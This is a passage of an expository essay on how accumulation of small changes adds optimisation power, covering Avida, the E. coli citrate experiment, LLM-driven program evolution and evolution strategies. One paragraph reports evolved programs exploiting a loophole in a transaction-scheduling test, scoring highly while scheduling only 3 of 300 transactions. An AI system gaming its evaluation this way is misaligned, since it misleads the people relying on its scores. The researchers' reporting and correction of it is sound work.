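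The final step, by contrast, looks more powerful in isolation than it was. The first program to perform EQU in this population had 60 instructions, and removing any of 35 of them destroyed the function. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor and 26 had evolved earlier, so the last mutation supplied only one. Many of those 26 had spread because they helped with simpler functions. Someone who examined only step 111 would see a single mutation produce the most valuable ability in the environment. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

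### Replaying the history of a bacterium

Lenski has also kept twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolving in the laboratory for decades. Their food is glucose, but the liquid they live in also contains a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), cells in one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years. After 30 years, no other population had done so.

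The long wait might mean that the ability needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or that other mutations had to come first. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving frozen ancestors from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the only obstacle had been a rare mutation, old and recent ancestors should have evolved citrate use equally often. Citrate use rarely evolved again, but it did so more often from the later ancestors.

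This is a cleaner test of accumulation than the Avida experiment, because the conditions were the same and only the inherited genotype differed. It is good evidence for Neander's claim that earlier changes can make a later one more likely. But it does not show that selection accumulated those earlier changes because they were useful, since a mutation can also spread by chance or alongside a better one. It also does not make the outcome predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes two meanings of "contingency", an unlikely event and an event that depends on an earlier one. Citrate use seems to have been contingent in both senses.

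Blount and colleagues later found the mutation that first let the bacteria use citrate when oxygen is present. It duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on in the presence of oxygen. The new ability was weak, and further mutations improved it.

Leon and colleagues conclude that the innovation also depended on the population keeping its potential to adapt until competition eased. In an asexual population, a lineage with a slight advantage usually disappears if other lineages are gaining larger ones at the same time. A first, weak form of citrate use could therefore fail while rivals were still improving rapidly at using glucose. If so, a step's success depends on the state of the whole population as well as on the genotype in which it occurs, which makes it hard to explain from that organism alone.

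### Programs that language models rewrite

Engineers can remove accumulation much more easily than biologists can. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs in a loop. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model, which proposes changes. An automatic test then scores the new program, and the database stores it. The system used this loop to find a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

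Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's loop contributed by comparing it with a version that gave the language model the same initial program every time. They used two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. Averaged over three runs, the full loop did better on both. On the matrix problem, results also got worse when they replaced AlphaEvolve's mixture of language models with one small model, so the loop and the quality of its steps both contributed.

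The language model that proposes each step has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, and it can rewrite a whole algorithm in one proposal. The comparison therefore measures what accumulation adds to steps that are already skilled, and has little bearing on what it adds to random mutation.

Even skilled proposals soon stop improving if nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, a 2026 study of control programs for mobile networks, gave each method 64 proposals per run. Asking the model to start from scratch each time gained little after the first few attempts, while three evolutionary versions kept improving. The weasel program has the same limitation if it generates each phrase from scratch.

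*DeltaEvolve* (2026) describes a test that kept inheritance but removed selection. The language model still saw earlier programs and their scores, but the system picked those programs at random instead of choosing the best. Performance collapsed, as it would in the weasel program without selection.

### The cost of looking back

An attempt that builds on earlier programs uses more tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) than a fresh one, because the model has to read those programs first. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They replayed the logs of 600 evolutionary runs, covering five tasks and three versions of the loop, and drew 8,000 independent programs for each task. One evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and one independent attempt used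 between 4,000 and 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

The table gives evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1 is a tie. Each range covers the three versions of the loop.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
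| Cloudcast (sending data between servers) | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling language-model requests) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accumulation clearly helped only on the Heilbronn problem, where further edits could keep improving a good program. Oved and colleagues conclude that on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good and uses far fewer resources.

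A small advantage in score can be a large advantage in bits. On circle packing, two versions of the loop beat the best of the 8,000 independent programs by 4%, while the last doubling of the number of independent programs improved their best score by 0.00%. If none of 8,000 draws does as well as the evolved program, the chance that one draw would do so is probably below 3 in 8,000. The evolved program's advantage over the language model's own proposals is then at least 11 bits, and it could be far more. The experiment is good evidence that accumulation often brings little practical improvement at this cost, but it doesn't show that independent sampling would eventually reach the same results.

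The comparison also covered only about the first fifth of the evolutionary runs, because the pool of independent programs was too small to match the rest. The evolutionary scores were still rising at that point. The choice of language model matters too. A second model gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks, but with a third, evolution's lead on Cloudcast was between 53% and 59%.

On transaction scheduling, one evolved program scored five times as high as independent sampling, but only because the automatic test accepted a schedule with just 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, programs using this loophole filled the top 69 places. Once Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, evolution's lead over independent sampling fell to 2%. Selection had built on what the test rewarded rather than what its designers wanted, so this is a clear case of the environment determining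 what accumulation produces.

### How much machinery accumulation needs

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removed almost everything from the loop except accumulation. They prompt a language model for a batch of edits to one program, keep the best result if it is at least as good as that program, and start the next round from whichever program they kept. This is Dawkins's procedure with a language model in place of the copying errors. In the control condition, which they call repeated sampling, the model edits the initial program every time. Both methods use the same number of responses from the model.

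Hill Sampling did better on packing 26 circles into a square. Its best run needed 14 rounds of 512 edits, 7,168 in total, to produce the best packing published at the time. It also gave the best results on Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping functions. It did no better than the control on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers.

The starting program may explain that failure. It searched among numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets may contain numbers in the millions. All the methods reached about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues then dropped the initial program, told the model roughly what a good set looks like and switched to another model, and the score rose to 99%. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Still, keeping the best program evidently does little good if its neighbours are all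 poor.

Beck and colleagues also tried adding archives of past programs, separate subpopulations and several ways of preserving variety on the Erdős problem, but none gave a significant improvement. By contrast, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as its full system to reach the same score on circle packing. Extra components may therefore reduce the number of evaluations needed in some settings, but the Hill Sampling results are strong evidence that accumulation can work without them.

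Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system, with two simple methods. One samples programs independently, and the other shows the language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Each method had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method with random earlier programs did so on six. On the Heilbronn problem, where a higher score is better, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the method with random earlier programs 0.0365. Building on earlier programs again helped on this problem, though ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so its exact rank means little.

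The success of randomly chosen earlier programs is hard to reconcile with *DeltaEvolve*, where random selection made performance collapse. The tasks and models differed, and a program that runs without errors has already passed one test. It remains unclear how much selection between rounds matters when the proposer can improve a mediocre program.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that reformulating one problem helped more than any choice of search method. The problem came from Fourier analysis, and lower scores were better. All three methods reached 0.3521 on the original version. After the researchers made the problem easier to optimise and allowed a wider range of functions, all three reached 0.3482 at the same cost. The reformulation helped methods with and without accumulation alike, as one would expect if power comes from the environment.

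Splitting a fixed number of proposals among more, shorter runs can work better than making each run longer. In *Evolution or Illusion* (2026), Oved and colleagues looked for the best split. With about 800 proposals for PRISM, one version of the loop did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and another with 36 runs of 22. One likely reason is that improvements come early. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) found the same pattern in other evolutionary searches, even though each proposal changes the population that later ones inherit. Another step adds little to a run that has stopped improving, whereas a new run may reach a higher peak.

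### Guessing a network's weights

Neural networks trained by gradient descent fit their training examples and often handle new ones well. An older line of research separated these two results by finding a network's weights without gradient descent.

In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues estimated how often randomly chosen weights would produce each function that fits the training examples. They found that this correlated strongly with how often stochastic gradient descent arrives at each function. In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used a more direct method with small networks and small training sets, drawing weights at random until a network fitted all the examples. These networks did about as well on new examples as those trained by gradient descent.

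The guessed and trained networks fit the training examples equally well, so they have the same number of bits of optimisation if one ranks networks by training performance alone. Since they also do about equally well on new examples, the architecture (the way the network connects its parts) seems to explain much of the generalisation. Most weight settings that fit the training examples apparently also give sensible answers on other inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no architecture can have this advantage for every possible task.

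Accumulation is still needed to find a fit when there are many examples, because random guessing would take too long. If a random network were equally likely to produce any set of yes-or-no answers, fitting 10 examples would take about 1,000 guesses, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. Real networks favour some answers over others, so these figures are only a guide, but this growth is why the experiments had to be small.

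Later work suggests that gradient descent does account for some of the generalisation. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reported in 2024 that making networks wider improved generalisation when they used gradient descent but not when they guessed the weights. In 2025, Yotam Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of network, guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider. The similarity that Chiang and colleagues found may therefore not extend to the very wide networks that engineers use.

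### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies are a way to train a network without calculating gradients. The computer makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy and scores them. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Beck and colleagues used 64 copies in each round, arranged in 32 pairs with opposite noise. In a simplified notation, the new weights are

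θ′ = θ + (α/32σ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the noise for pair i, σ sets its size, and Rᵢ measures how much better the copy with +εᵢ scored than the copy with −εᵢ. The learning rate α sets how far the weights move. The average step points roughly up the slope of the score, for the same reason that the average change from tiny random mutations followed by selection does.

Xin Qiu and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies can adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. In several of their tests, the method outperformed reinforcement learning, the usual method, which calculates gradients. Long chains of improvements can therefore work with different kinds of step. But gradient descent had already trained these models extensively, so the tests do not show that evolution strategies could have produced them from scratch. Yulu Gan and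 Phillip Isola argue that useful variants are common close to the weights of large trained models. If they are right, earlier training supplies much of what evolution strategies find.

Beck and colleagues tested accumulation in the weights directly by setting the learning rate, α, to zero. Each round still tries 64 noisy copies, but always starts from the same weights. On circle packing, a learning rate above zero improved the average program the model wrote, but a rate of zero produced the best single program of the learning rates tested. Ordinary repeated sampling from the unaltered model found better programs than either, and Hill Sampling found the best overall.

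Accumulation in the weights thus made the model better on average but worse at producing one exceptional program. In some runs, Beck and colleagues kept the model's responses from becoming too similar by making its choice of words more random, but the best programs did not improve. Rewarding each noisy copy for the best of eight responses did not solve the problem either. The tests used few runs and a limited range of settings, so another version of evolution strategies might do better.

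Adding evolution strategies to Hill Sampling did not significantly improve results on the Erdős problem either. With the same language model and test, keeping the best program helped, but keeping the weight changes did not. Whether accumulation adds optimisation power therefore depends on what the process keeps and on whether its results are ranked by their average or their best.
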